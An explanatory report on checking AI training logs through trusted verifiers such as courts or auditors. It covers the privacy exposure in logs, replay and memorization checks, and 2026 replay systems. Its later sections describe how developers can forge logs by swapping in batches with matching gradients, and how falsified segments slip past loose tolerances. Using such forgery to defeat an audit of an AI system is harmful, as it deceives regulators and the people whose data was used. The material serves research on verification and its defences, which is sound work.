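# Checking AI training logs through a trusted third party, with private data protected by law

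## What is a training log, and why show it to a trusted third party?

A training log is the record of how someone trained an AI model: the data used at each step, the settings, and copies of the model saved along the way. Some papers call it a training transcript. A developer who must prove what a model did or did not learn from can produce the log as evidence, and a doubter can rerun parts of the training to see whether the results match. But the log of a modern model is full of other people's personal data and copyrighted work, as well as the developer's own trade secrets, so the developer can hardly hand it to the doubter. The developer can instead show it to a trusted third party, such as a court, regulator or auditor, whom the law forbids to disclose its contents.

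### How training works and what a log keeps

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers in it, the weights. They usually start out random, and training changes them in many small steps. At each step the software takes a small sample of the training data, called a batch, and measures how wrong the model's predictions on that batch are. This measure is the loss. The software then works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight (the gradient) and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols:

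W(t+1) = W(t) − η · g(t)

Here W(t) is the set of all weights at step t, g(t) is the gradient on that step's batch, and η is the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move. An epoch is one full pass through the dataset. A run of E epochs with S steps each takes E × S steps.

A log is worth keeping because, as the formula shows, the new weights depend only on the old weights, the batch and the settings, apart from small rounding differences between chips. Anyone who has those three things can redo the step and compare the results. To pick the starting weights or shuffle the data, the software uses a random number generator that starts from a number called the seed, so anyone who knows the seed can repeat those random choices too.

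*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea of proving a training run this way. Its log has four parts: the model's weights, saved only every so many steps because they take up a lot of storage; the index numbers of the data items in each batch; a signature of those items; and auxiliary information such as the settings, the model's architecture and the loss function. Each saved copy of the weights is a checkpoint, and the steps between two consecutive checkpoints are a segment. Developers commonly save checkpoints anyway, so the log adds little work to training.

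*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) and *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) define the log differently, as the settings, the training data in order, and the checkpoints. The difference matters for privacy because this log includes the training documents themselves, while Jia and colleagues' log can refer to a document by its number and leave the document on the developer's disks.

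Two actual runs give an idea of the scale. Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights, for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, published the complete log of a larger model, with 1.61 billion weights. It covers 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps, with about 4.7 million tokens in each batch for most of the run and a checkpoint every 100 steps. All the randomness comes from one seed, 42. The log also gives the mix of data: two thirds general web pages, 13% educational pages, 12% computer code and 8% science and mathematics. Each checkpoint must hold the weights plus two running averages per weight that the training software carries from step to step. That takes roughly 16 gigabytes, so the 800 or so checkpoints fill about 13 terabytes,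 even though the model is small by current standards. Most commercial developers could not release everything, but Donaghy and colleagues could because they had built the dataset from public sources.

### Hashes and commitments

A log that a developer writes after a dispute has begun is weak evidence. The developer needs a way to show, without publishing the log, that it existed before the dispute and has not changed since.

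The usual tool is a hash, a short fingerprint that a standard function computes from a file. Changing one letter of the file changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint. So a developer can publish the hash of a log today and reveal the log years later, and anyone can then recompute the hash to check that it matches. A value published early for this purpose is called a commitment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a commitment as roughly "a tamper-evident digital fingerprint".

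In Jia and colleagues' scheme, signatures in the log commit the developer to its training data. The developer encrypts the log so that only the verifier (the party that checks it) can read it, signs it, and can have it timestamped or put the proof in a public ledger. The developer doesn't have to hand over any training data until the verifier asks for particular batches, which the verifier then compares with the recorded signatures. This stops a dishonest developer from publishing a log with no real data behind it and making up a dataset to fit it later.

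Newer designs link the commitments together. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) uses a signed chain in which each record incorporates the one before it, so altering an old record breaks the chain. Others can then check whether a given item was included in the training data or left out, while the training method stays private.

A plain hash does not hide a short or predictable item. Someone who wants to find the telephone number behind a hash can hash every possible number and look for the match. Proper commitment schemes prevent this by mixing in a secret random value. A more serious limit is that a commitment fixes only what the developer claimed and when, so a developer can commit to a false log as easily as to a true one. Whether a verifier would detect a forged log is a separate problem.

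### Whose secrets are in the log

The private data in a log can belong to people other than the developer. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the many people who have a stake in a dataset collected from the web. They include the data subject, whom the data is about; the data owner, who typically created the item and holds the copyright; and the model developer. For example, a photograph used to train a company's model can show a patient and belong to a photographer.

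The people whose data was used for training have the most to lose, and most of them don't know that a log exists. Hong and colleagues audited CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion images with captions, and found credit card numbers and passport numbers. They estimated that at least 136,000 of the images show people's résumés. The makers of the collection had run a tool to blur faces, but the audit estimated that it missed at least 100 million of them. In LAION-5B, an earlier collection of the same type, one person found their own medical records. Anyone could download these datasets. Private ones may hold even more sensitive material. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) points out that a company such as Google could train on its huge stores of user data from email and search.

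Copyright holders worry instead that another copy of their work will harm them by reaching the wrong hands, even though the work may already be for sale or free to read. A publisher that licensed its archive to one developer has probably not agreed to let outside experts hold it too.

A training log also contains the developer's secrets: the weights, code, settings and mix of data. The last checkpoint is the finished model. Shavit notes that once others have a model's weights, they can copy them undetectably and run them on consumer hardware. A competitor could learn from the rest of the log how to build the next model.

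A developer can waive secrecy only for its own information. A company willing to disclose its own records to win a lawsuit still has no right to disclose a stranger's medical file. Encryption alone does not solve this problem because, as Chan and colleagues observe, a verifier who receives encrypted weights has to decrypt them before running the check.

### Why anyone would ask for a check

Jia and colleagues had ownership disputes in mind, such as when a thief copies a model and claims to have built it. The thief has only the final weights, while the true owner can also produce the full record of the training that led to them. Jia and colleagues describe the verifier in such a case as a legal entity that settles the dispute.

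Perhaps more often, the dispute is about data. A person or publisher suspects that a developer used their material without consent. Their evidence tends to be membership inference, a statistical test that guesses from a model's behaviour whether a given item was in its training data. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) describes a hypothetical auditor who runs such a test and goes to court over a privacy violation or breach of copyright. The developer responds with a log that appears to list all the model's training data. The paper also mentions a developer accused of leaving out data, for instance about a minority group, to bias the model.

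The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act let people withdraw data that they once allowed a company to use. If a model has already learned from that data, the company may have to remove the data's influence, which researchers call machine unlearning, and then show that it has done so. One way to show it is with a log of a training run that left out the withdrawn data.

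Governments may want logs to enforce rules on training itself. According to Shavit, a verifier could use a log to establish how much computing power went into the model, whether its training text contained code for cyberattacks, what share of the steps used a particular training method, and how well the finished model does on agreed tests. The verifier might be a national regulator checking a company, or one government checking another. A private contract can also create a need for logs. Chan and colleagues want a national data trust, a public body that would collect training data and license it to commercial developers for a share of their revenue. The trust would need to know that its licensees trained only on its data.

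Some of these cases require more of a log than others. A log is enough to settle who owns a model if it leads to that model and a thief could not have produced it with little computing power. Showing that a model never saw a certain book requires a complete log, which must also be the only history that could plausibly have produced those weights. Choi and colleagues explain the difference by how much computing power a cheater might use. Jia and colleagues' scheme has to withstand only cheaters who use less than the original training took, while a check on training data has to withstand a developer who might use far more than that to hide something.

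### The proposal

Kong and colleagues met the privacy problem head on. In their scenario, an accuser names an item and the developer replies with a log of training on a dataset that lacks it. That log lists every other item in the dataset. To clear itself of misusing one person's record, the developer would have to show the accuser everyone else's. (Their developer is in fact lying, since the paper is about how to forge such a log. An honest log would expose just as much.)

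They list three remedies. One is for the developer to use zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The developer would first prove that the disputed item does not appear in the dataset, then commit to the dataset and prove that it had computed the log correctly from it. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that a developer could publish the certificate, and nobody would need an independent auditor or a trusted third party. But in September 2026, Liu and Sharma still found cryptographic proofs of whole training runs usually too slow to be practical.

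Another remedy is to build the log from public data, so that there is nothing private to expose. In Kong and colleagues' version, the developer searches a public dataset that resembles the private one for batches that would have moved the weights in nearly the same way. They expect a worse fit, because the developer has to replace every batch and can't use any of the original items. But this produces a made-up training history, so an honest developer can use the remedy only if the training data was public from the start, as it was for Donaghy and colleagues. Even then, Hong and colleagues' audit gives reason not to assume that public data is harmless.

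The remaining remedy is for a trusted third party to read and check the log, with the privacy of the data "protected via legal obligations", in Kong and colleagues' words. They describe the idea in three sentences and do not say which obligations would apply, who would impose them, or what would happen to a verifier who broke them.

Their examples of a trusted third party are a judge, a juror and "regulatory bodies such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation". The last example is a mistake, because the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) is an advocacy group, not a regulator. It describes itself as a donor-funded American nonprofit that defends civil liberties through lawsuits, policy analysis, activism and technology development. The mistake affects the argument because EFF has no public powers. It cannot order a company to produce a log, fine one that refuses, or issue a binding finding.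 It could check a log if both sides agreed, but its duty of secrecy would then depend on the contract they signed. A judge, by contrast, can demand evidence and punish people who disclose it.

Chan and colleagues reached the same idea in the same year while considering licensing. Their data trust would check its licensees with Jia and colleagues' method. They expected commercial developers to hesitate to reveal their logs, so the trust could either do the checking in-house and in secret or rely on third-party verifiers "whose secrecy would be enforced legally". They give no further detail about the verifiers. The in-house option looks weaker because the trust would be collecting royalties from the developers whose logs it was checking.

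Choi and colleagues assume a trusted verifier without arguing for one. Their methods require a verifier who can receive the training data and weights and whom everyone trusts to keep them secure. Choi and colleagues leave confidentiality to future work. The same assumption appears in writing on treaties. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a check in which the operator of a data centre gives the entire log to another data centre that both sides trust.

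Shavit's design shows that this assumption is optional, because its verifier never sees the raw data. The developer first hands over only hashes of the log, and later loads the real contents onto a "trusted cluster", a set of computers that both parties trust and that has no outside connection. The check runs there and the verifier learns the result. The parties still have to trust these computers, but they can both inspect them and don't have to rely on a person's discretion.

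One reason to let a person read the log instead is that this can be done now, with ordinary software. A better reason is that a verifier with the log open can follow up on a surprise. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that zero-knowledge proofs give access to data or operations that the parties have specified in advance. Suppose a photographer complains about one picture. An exact-match test of the kind Kong and colleagues propose would pass a dataset that contains the picture with a single pixel altered, but a person who can search the data has a fair chance of finding it.

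### What the proposal takes for granted

None of these papers defends the trusted verifier at length, so we have to infer what it depends on, which seems to be four things.

The verifier needs suitable chips, and people who know how to use them, to replay a segment, which means running it again from its first checkpoint. Choi and colleagues warn that if a developer trained on specialised or very expensive hardware, a verifier might be unable to reproduce even parts of the run. Chan and colleagues expected that their trust would need to hire engineers or find trusted partners who had them, and that the computing bill would be large, especially with several developers to check. Liu and Sharma go further and call it intractable, at current scales, for a single third party to do all the checking.

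The third party also has to be neutral. Chan and colleagues worried that developers might lobby the government, corrupt the board members of their proposed data trust, or bribe the people who hold the data. They also worried that a government that funded the trust might influence its decisions. They suggest open funding, strict rules on conflicts of interest, and regular review by independent groups. A verifier of logs would face the same pressures, and seeing the product of every company it examines would be an added temptation. An advocacy group that brings lawsuits over technology would struggle to look neutral to the companies it might sue.

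Next, the duty of secrecy has to work. A statute, court order or contract has to impose it on everyone who handles the log, and the penalty for breaking it has to outweigh the gain from a leak. Someone also has to notice the leak. Chan and colleagues discuss the reverse case, in which a developer leaks data that the trust has lent it, and concede that the trust can only threaten disciplinary action once it discovers the leak. The same limit applies when a verifier leaks a log, and although punishment may deter later leaks, it can't make a leaked medical record private again.

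Finally, the verifier has to be able to keep the data secure, because a legal duty restrains only the people who owe it and does not stop an intruder. The risk starts before a verifier is involved, since the developer must keep the log in case someone asks for it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that merely storing such data could lead to leaks and may conflict with data protection rules. Each copy sent to a verifier adds another place an intruder could break into. Choi and colleagues suggest that in principle the developer might give the verifier only hashes, and supply the full data and weights only on a secure cluster during the check.

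## How does a verifier check a log, and how much private data must it see?

In the basic check, called replay, the verifier reruns a segment of the training and compares the result with the next checkpoint in the log. Replaying every segment would take about as much computing as the original training. Choi and colleagues point out that a government that replayed all the training of every model would have to spend as much on computing as all the AI developers combined. So verifiers replay a sample of segments, and the choice of sample affects both how likely they are to catch a false log and how much private data they see.

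### Proof of learning, step by step

Most later checks build on proof of learning, a scheme that Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021. The prover is the party that trained the model and offers the log as evidence. It first encrypts, signs and dates the log so that a thief can neither copy it nor claim to have published it earlier.

The verifier checks the signature, decrypts the log and examines the starting weights. If it didn't examine the starting weights, a thief could train a stolen model a little further and claim that the stolen weights were a random start. If the prover says the weights started out random, the verifier runs a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each layer to check whether its weights could plausibly have come from the stated random distribution. The verifier rejects the log if any layer fails. If training began from an existing model, the prover must also supply a log for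 that model, and so on back to a random start. Each extra log adds a risk of wrong rejection. If a genuine log passes 99% of the time, a chain of three passes about 97% of the time.

Next, the verifier chooses which segments to check. It measures how far the weights moved between each pair of consecutive checkpoints and picks the few segments in each epoch with the largest moves. Jia and colleagues reason that honest training usually moves the weights in small steps, while a forger who takes shortcuts tends to leave large jumps. Checking only a few segments also reduces the computation needed.

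For each chosen segment, the verifier checks the batches against the signatures in the log, replays the steps, and accepts the segment if

d(W′, W) ≤ δ

Here W′ is the set of weights the replay produced, W is the next checkpoint in the log, and d measures the distance between them. The tolerance δ is the largest distance the verifier will attribute to hardware noise. If the distance for any segment exceeds δ, the whole log fails.

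The tolerance must be loose enough to accept honest provers but tight enough to reject forgeries. Jia and colleagues say that the verifier should calibrate it before the check, because the right value depends on the chips, the model's architecture, the dataset, the settings and the length of a segment. They suggest using the average size of a few ordinary training steps. In a blog post on the scheme, *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) instead describe a tolerance of about a hundredth of the average distance between two models trained independently on the same data with the same settings. They also report that replaying the one or two largest updates in each epoch was enough to catch the forgeries they tried.

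The original paper mentions that both the tolerance and the number of replays could be "mandated by law". The number of replays would be easier to regulate, because one minimum could apply to everyone. A tolerance that suits one model on one type of chip would be wrong for another, so a sensible rule would prescribe how to measure the tolerance instead of setting a figure. The rule would also have to specify what happens after a failure. If the tolerance wrongly rejected one honest segment in a thousand, and these errors were independent, a check of 60 segments would fail an honest prover about 6% of the time. The verifier should therefore replay the failed segment on another machine before accusing anyone of fraud.

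### How much of the dataset the verifier sees

When the training data is private, the prover at first hands over only its hashes and reveals a batch once the verifier has chosen its segment, which Jia and colleagues call lazy verification. The expected share of the dataset that the verifier ends up seeing is

1 − (1 − Qk/S)^E

In each epoch of S steps, the verifier replays Q segments of k steps each. It therefore sees a share Qk/S of the data, and a given item stays hidden through that epoch with probability 1 − Qk/S. The formula assumes that the data is reshuffled for every epoch, so the item stays hidden through all E epochs with probability (1 − Qk/S)^E.

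In a run with S = 1,000, k = 10, Q = 1 and E = 10, the verifier replays 1% of the training and sees about 10% of the data. With S = 390, k = 100, Q = 1 and E = 200, which would fit a small image model trained on 50,000 pictures in batches of 128, the verifier replays about a quarter of the training and sees practically all the data. It has already seen 95% of the pictures after replaying segments from the first ten epochs. Lazy verification gives almost no privacy in this case, because a picture that isn't replayed in one epoch is almost always replayed in another.

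Long language-model runs often go through most of their text only about once. With E = 1, the share is Qk/S, which can be very small. In the OPEN-1B run, whose complete log Donaghy and colleagues published, one segment is 100 steps out of 80,957, or 0.12% of the run. But that segment holds about 470 million tokens, as much text as several thousand books, so it can still expose a lot of people.

The formula leaves out two kinds of exposure. First, the prover hands over every checkpoint at the start, because the verifier needs them all to find the largest updates. The verifier therefore has the finished model and the training settings before it replays anything. Second, replay tests only whether the log is true, so someone must still search the log for the disputed item. Hashes find only exact copies, so this can mean searching the text of the whole dataset. In many copyright and privacy disputes,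 the verifier would need far more data than the formula suggests.

### The odds of catching a false segment

A prover who knows that the verifier will replay the largest updates can try to keep the false segments small. Most of the newer systems therefore choose at least some segments at random, after the prover has committed to the log. If a fraction f of the segments is false and the verifier replays m random ones, the chance of hitting at least one false segment is

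1 − (1 − f)^m

If the verifier replays m = 60 segments, it has about a 95% chance of catching a prover who falsified 5% of them. If the prover falsified only 0.1% of the segments, the chance is about 6%, and the verifier would need about 3,000 replays to reach 95%. These odds assume that the verifier recognises a false segment whenever it replays one.

Random replay can give good evidence that a log is broadly true, but it can easily miss a single omitted item. A whole book fits into one batch of a run like OPEN-1B, and a patient's record takes up far less. If the prover trained on the book once and removed it from the log, only one of the roughly 810 segments would be false. If the verifier replayed 60 segments at random, it would have about a 7% chance of including the false one, and it would see some 28 billion tokens of other people's text. To show that one book or one patient's record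 was absent, the verifier would have to replay nearly the whole run.

A heavy penalty can partly make up for a low chance of detection. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) calculates that to deter a cheater who cares only about the expected payoff, the penalty must be more than (1 − P)/P times the gain from cheating, where P is the chance of detection. If P is 95%, a penalty of about a twentieth of the gain is enough. If P is 6%, the penalty has to be about 16 times the gain, and the cheater has to believe that someone will enforce it.

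### Testing what the model remembers

In 2023, Choi and colleagues found a cheaper test that needs no retraining. It relies on a habit of language models: for a while after training on a document, a model predicts that document unusually well. They measure this as

M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out text) − (loss on document d)

Held-out text is similar text that the prover kept out of training, and W is the checkpoint under test. A high value means that the model does better on d than on held-out text. Choi and colleagues measured memorization of each segment's data at each checkpoint of their GPT-2 run. On average, it peaked at the checkpoint right after the model had trained on the data, then slowly faded. So if a log places certain documents in the seventh segment, the verifier can test whether memorization of them jumps at the seventh checkpoint.

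A sample of the data is enough to check for memorization, because memorization shows up in individual documents. Choi and colleagues sampled 1% of the data in each segment, which took 1.3% of the computing used for training, assuming that running a model takes a third as much computing as training it. Replay, by contrast, needs every document in the chosen segment. The full protocol from Choi and colleagues still gives the verifier all the data, weights and code. It also fixes the data order in advance, which makes it harder to construct a second training history for the same model.

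The test detected checkpoints that the researchers had made by blending two real ones, and cases where the prover had skipped as little as 5% of the data it claimed to have used. It did not detect extra data. When the researchers secretly added 5% computer code to one segment, or 50% more of the same kind of text, the memorization scores looked normal, because the verifier can't test documents it doesn't know about. The weights moved suspiciously far in that segment, however, and replay confirmed the problem. A modest amount of extra data in a few segments would still escape both checks, and Choi and colleagues say that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations.

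The effect was stronger in larger models, up to the largest tested, which had 1 billion weights. It weakened near the end of training, when the steps get smaller. In 2026, Liu and Sharma compared their system with the memorization test and again found that the test did not reliably catch added data.

### Why an honest replay gives different weights

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit of the result. The graphics processors (GPUs) normally used for training split each large sum among thousands of parallel threads, and different models of GPU split it differently. The small differences in the results carry into the next step and grow.

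For their 2024 paper *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh trained the same image classifier on three types of NVIDIA GPU. They used the same software and seed, and the settings that are supposed to make results repeatable, but accuracy still varied from 89.9% to 90.7% across the GPUs.

The remedy is to calculate with extra digits and round the results at regular points. Rounding removes most small errors, but sometimes a value lies so close to the boundary that one GPU rounds up and another rounds down. The prover therefore records the direction of rounding in the doubtful cases, and the verifier copies it. In tests, this method produced identical weights on all three GPU types for an image model with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million.

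If retraining reproduces the weights exactly, both sides can compare hashes and need no tolerance. In Srivastava and colleagues' scheme, an auditor retrains the whole model. If the final hashes differ, the two sides run a binary search, halving the disputed stretch each time, to find the first checkpoint where they disagree. With 1,000 checkpoints, this takes about ten comparisons. A judge then reruns only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it, perhaps a single epoch, to see who is right. This suits a judge with little computing power, but the auditor has to pay for a second training run and receives the entire dataset.

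### Replay systems in 2026

Four systems from 2026 take different approaches to replay. Liu and Sharma's system, Training Witnesses, checks models trained from scratch. The other three concentrate on fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, usually on a smaller dataset. In each case, a customer hires a company to fine-tune a model and wants to know that it did the job properly. Xia and colleagues give the evidence to an auditor with the same type of chip as the company. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives it to a committee whose members may use different chips. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does the replay in a secure enclave, a protected area of a chip that runs code the chip's operator cannot read or alter.

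| System | Largest model tested | Added cost | What the verifier receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Sharma | 2 billion weights | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | A certificate, plus the starting and final weights |
| Xia and colleagues | 14 billion weights | 13% to 50% more training time, measured on a model with 7 billion weights | Data and checkpoints for replayed steps, and reported losses for all steps |
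| Su and colleagues | 4 billion weights | 14% more computing | The whole dataset and the chosen checkpoints |
| Jin and colleagues | 14 billion weights | 11% to 36% more training time on language models | Hashes, and the result of each check |

The overhead figures are not directly comparable because Xia et al. and Jin et al. count only the extra work during training, while the other two figures include replays.

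Liu and Sharma avoid most problems with hardware noise by replaying updates on the trainer's own machines. At each update, their software records a hash of the batch and compressed fingerprints of the weights before and after. It then computes a random number from that record to decide whether to replay the update, so the trainer must commit to the result before learning whether the software will check it. In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, the software replayed 1% of updates. The verifier can check the finished certificate on a single processor core, without any of the training data.

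The certificate also contains hashes of short runs of text, so a verifier can check whether a given passage was in the data. Only exact text will match, and anyone allowed to run this check can also test guesses about what the dataset contains. The certificate can be trusted only if the checking program can, and that program runs on computers the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma scramble the program's code and assume that the trainer cannot copy or alter it. They found that the system almost always caught data tampering on the scale needed to poison a model. A single hidden book is harder to catch. If the trainer used it in one update and left it out of the record, the program would have about a 1% chance of replaying that update.

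Xia and colleagues require each replayed step to match the company's record exactly. The company commits to a record of every step, saves the full training state at intervals, and seals the log. The auditor then chooses which steps to check. Most come from the 15% that look most unusual, judging by the reported losses and the sizes of the updates, and the rest are drawn at random from the remaining records. In tests on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, all 2,100 replayed steps matched to the last bit. The auditor needs the same type of chip and the same software as the company. The company has to use slower, repeatable calculations throughout training, and these account for nearly all the overhead.

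In one complete trial, the researchers fine-tuned a model for 100 steps and planted three falsifications. The auditor drew ten steps, accepted the first seven and rejected the eighth, where the company had reported an update of size zero and the replay gave about 0.085. Training had taken 363 seconds, and the audit took about 145 even though it stopped early. Checking suspicious steps first reduced the work of an audit by 49% and 67% in two tests where the company had changed the learning rate. But it increased the work by 38% in a test where the company had skipped updates, because those steps didn't look unusual. In all three tests, the researchers decided how many steps to check using their knowledge of the cheating, which a real auditor wouldn't have.

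The auditor receives the batches, checkpoints and training states for every step it replays, as well as the reported loss and update size for every step in the run. To check one step, it has to start from the nearest earlier checkpoint, so it also sees the data for the steps in between. With a checkpoint every five steps, an auditor who draws 10 steps out of 200 has to replay about 28, and so sees 14% of the batches instead of 5%. The prototype's hashes also don't hide their contents, because the prototype mixes in a public value where a proper commitment needs a secret one.

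Su and colleagues also use a tolerance but measure the difference in another way. Before the job starts, someone runs the same honest training on several types of GPU (ten in their tests, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD) and records how much the gradients differ. The limit is three times the differences in these runs. The committee compares the whole spread of differences with this limit, so that averaging doesn't hide a large error in a few weights. In the tests, this check caught every shortcut in the replayed segments, including a change to a single input token.

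Su and colleagues also tested the older kind of tolerance, a limit on the distance between two sets of weights. A cheating company tried to change the model's answers on chosen examples while staying within the limit. On a language model with 4 billion weights, it never succeeded with segments of one step, but it succeeded 31% of the time with segments of 400 steps and every time with segments of 2,000. Su and colleagues' own limit stopped the attack at every length. They had chosen the examples whose answers were easiest to change, so the success rates are probably higher than they would be for typical examples. Still, longer segments need a looser tolerance on the weights, which a cheater can exploit. Keeping segments short requires saving more checkpoints, which adds storage costs and complicates privacy.

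The 14% overhead that Su and colleagues report assumes a committee of five that replays 5% of the run, in segments of 2,000 steps. They estimate that recording rounding decisions, as Srivastava and colleagues do, would take more than 1,000 times as much storage. But all five members need the data, and the design treats the starting model and the dataset as public. Su and colleagues say it gives no data privacy during an audit.

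Jin and colleagues are more careful about secrecy, but they protect the model. Their customer supplies the training data, and the company refuses to reveal its weights. The customer chooses which parts of the run to check, and an enclave on the company's side recomputes them and reports whether they match within a tolerance. An enclave has too little memory for a large model, so the system divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the network over a few steps. If the company tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks and the customer checks 10 at random, the chance of detection is about 65%.

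A customer worried mainly about the data is better off checking only the first few layers, where the data enters the model, at every step. This covers every batch without recomputing the rest of the network. An outside verifier might use a similar arrangement to avoid handling private training data, though Jin and colleagues did not test that. The main practical drawback is storage, since their two language models needed between 131 and 304 gigabytes of records for 2,048 training examples. They also did not consider attacks on the enclave itself.

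These systems have made it easier to recognise a false segment once the verifier replays it. If the match has to be exact, even one hidden document should change the result. But the verifier still has to pick a false segment to replay, and better chips or tolerances don't make that more likely.

No one in this group has tested replay on a model as large as the largest commercial ones. The tests with 14 billion weights were short fine-tuning runs. At the OPEN-1B log's ratio of checkpoint size to weights, a model with a trillion weights would need about 10 terabytes for each checkpoint, and the verifier would need enough chips to load one and continue training from it. Choi and colleagues suggest a way to shorten the verifier's replay, which they leave for future work. The verifier could ask the prover to rerun a chosen segment on the prover's own computers and save checkpoints more often.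 The verifier would then choose a shorter segment from the new log and repeat the process until the segment is small enough to replay. Replaying even a single step would still require hardware that can run the whole model.

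## Can a log pass the check and still be false?

A successful replay shows that the batches in the log could have produced the checkpoints, not that they did. If other batches would have moved the weights in almost the same way, a developer can list those instead without changing the checkpoints. The result is a forged log, which passes replay but lists different data from those used in training.

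### How to rewrite a log

Forging is possible because training averages. The gradient for a step is the average of the gradients for all the items in the batch, and many different sets of items have nearly the same average. Suppose that batch B contains an item the developer wants to hide. The developer looks for a batch B′ without the item such that

‖g(B, W) − g(B′, W)‖ < ε

Here g(B, W) is the gradient of batch B at weights W, the bars measure the distance between the two gradients, and ε is the error that the forger can make without being caught. *zkUnlearner* (2025), which proposes a cryptographic proof of unlearning, calls a forgery exact if ε is zero and approximate if ε is a small positive number.

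In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) introduced this kind of false log while studying requests to delete personal data. A dishonest company could keep the same model instead of retraining it without the person's record. It would replace every batch in its log that contained the record and present the result as the log of a new training run.

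A training log can help expose someone who stole a model but fail to expose a developer who falsified their own log. The thief has to fake the whole log, whereas the developer already has a genuine one and only needs to alter a few entries.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that a log alone cannot prove that an item was absent from training. In their view, the only auditable claim a developer can make is that it followed a particular procedure designed for outsiders to check. They suggest using verifiable computation, a family of methods for proving that a program ran correctly.

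A developer can falsify a log without any skill when two sources contain identical text. The same news agency story may appear on a hundred websites, and a developer who trained on one newspaper's copy could log another site's copy instead. The replay would then match exactly, however strict the tolerance. This matters little to a copyright claim over the text itself, but a good deal to a newspaper that says the developer copied its site without permission.

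### Proof of repudiation

Kong and colleagues used forging as a defence against membership inference. When a test correctly identifies a record used to train the model, the developer responds with a "proof of repudiation", a forged log that omits the record.

Their software replaces each batch that contained the record and leaves the others unchanged. To find a replacement, it draws 200 random batches from the rest of the dataset and picks the one whose gradient is closest to the original's. One of their datasets was MNIST, which has 60,000 small images of handwritten digits. Training took 12,000 steps and used each image 20 times, so hiding one image takes about 4,000 gradient calculations, a third as many as the training itself. They also found ways to share the work between images, so that a developer could prepare an answer for every image in the dataset.

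They counted a proof as valid if the forged log led to a model very close to the original and membership tests gave the same answers on both models. By this measure, they could repudiate at least 98.8% of the images in MNIST and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Against the two newest tests, which are the most strictly designed to avoid false accusations, the figures rose to 99.9% and 95.7%. The models were small, with between 62,000 and 5.75 million weights.

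The method fails for outliers, because the rest of the dataset contains nothing similar enough to replace them. Kong and colleagues prove this for logistic regression, a simple model that chooses between two answers by adding up an item's weighted features, when it trains on one item at a time. Each item's gradient then points along that item's features. If the contested item has a component that no combination of the other items has, no other item can produce the same gradient, unless the model already predicts the contested item perfectly. It should therefore be harder to forge a log that leaves out a patient with a rare disease than one that leaves out a patient with a common disease.

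The forged dataset is also one item smaller than the real one, so an accuser who knows how many items the developer trained on can reject the log just by counting.

### Would a strict tolerance catch the forgery?

The tests by Kong and colleagues leave open whether a forged step would pass replay if the verifier set the tolerance no higher than hardware noise. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) examined this for similar forging methods in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*. They recomputed honest steps ten times each to measure the noise. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the recomputed weights differed from the logged ones by at most about a millionth. When the forger had to replace a whole batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest measured noise. It was only about 100 times the largest noise in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant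 digits and that developers commonly use for large language models.

Hiding a single item is easier because the forger can keep the rest of the batch. In bfloat16, with 100 items in a batch, the error was sometimes about the same size as the noise and sometimes ten times larger. In 32-bit arithmetic, it ranged from ten to nearly 100,000 times the noise. The error depended heavily on how well the model already predicted the item. An item that the model predicts well barely changes the weights, so the forger can replace it with another such item. Early in training, the model predicts very few items well, and a forger whose item appears in every epoch has to replace it then too.

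The text model in these tests had only about 658,000 weights, and nobody seems to have published a test of this kind of forgery on a large language model. Some features of large models would probably make forgery easier. In the OPEN-1B run, a 1,000-token article makes up about 0.02% of a batch, and if a document appears only once, a forger has only one step to forge. However, Su and colleagues' limit caught a change to a single input token, which suggests that forgery could still be detected, though a developer who searched for the best replacement might escape it.

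A verifier with the same type of chip, the same software and the same seeds can demand an exact match. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives conditions under which no other data could have produced the same step, and they are quick to check for a given checkpoint. Every checkpoint sampled in its experiments met them, including some that earlier researchers had considered forgeable. Suliman and colleagues object that this analysis covers only the existing attacks, which look for replacements within the original dataset. They prove that for some simple networks, infinitely many altered batches give exactly the same gradient. But the altered images in these batches may contain impossible pixel values, and they suspect that finding a valid batch would take an impractical amount of computing.

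Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, also think forgers have a hard task. They prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that the amount of possible data that imitates a given gradient to within ε shrinks at least as fast as

ε^((d − r)/2)

where d is the number of features in an item and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d − r is 20, for example, a tolerance ten times tighter leaves the forger at most about a ten-billionth as much room. Data drawn at random will almost never work, so the forger has to construct unusual data, which a verifier could look for with statistical tests. A verifier who can read the whole log is well placed to do this. The result has less force when the contested item is a tiny part of a huge batch, because almost any replacement may then be close enough.

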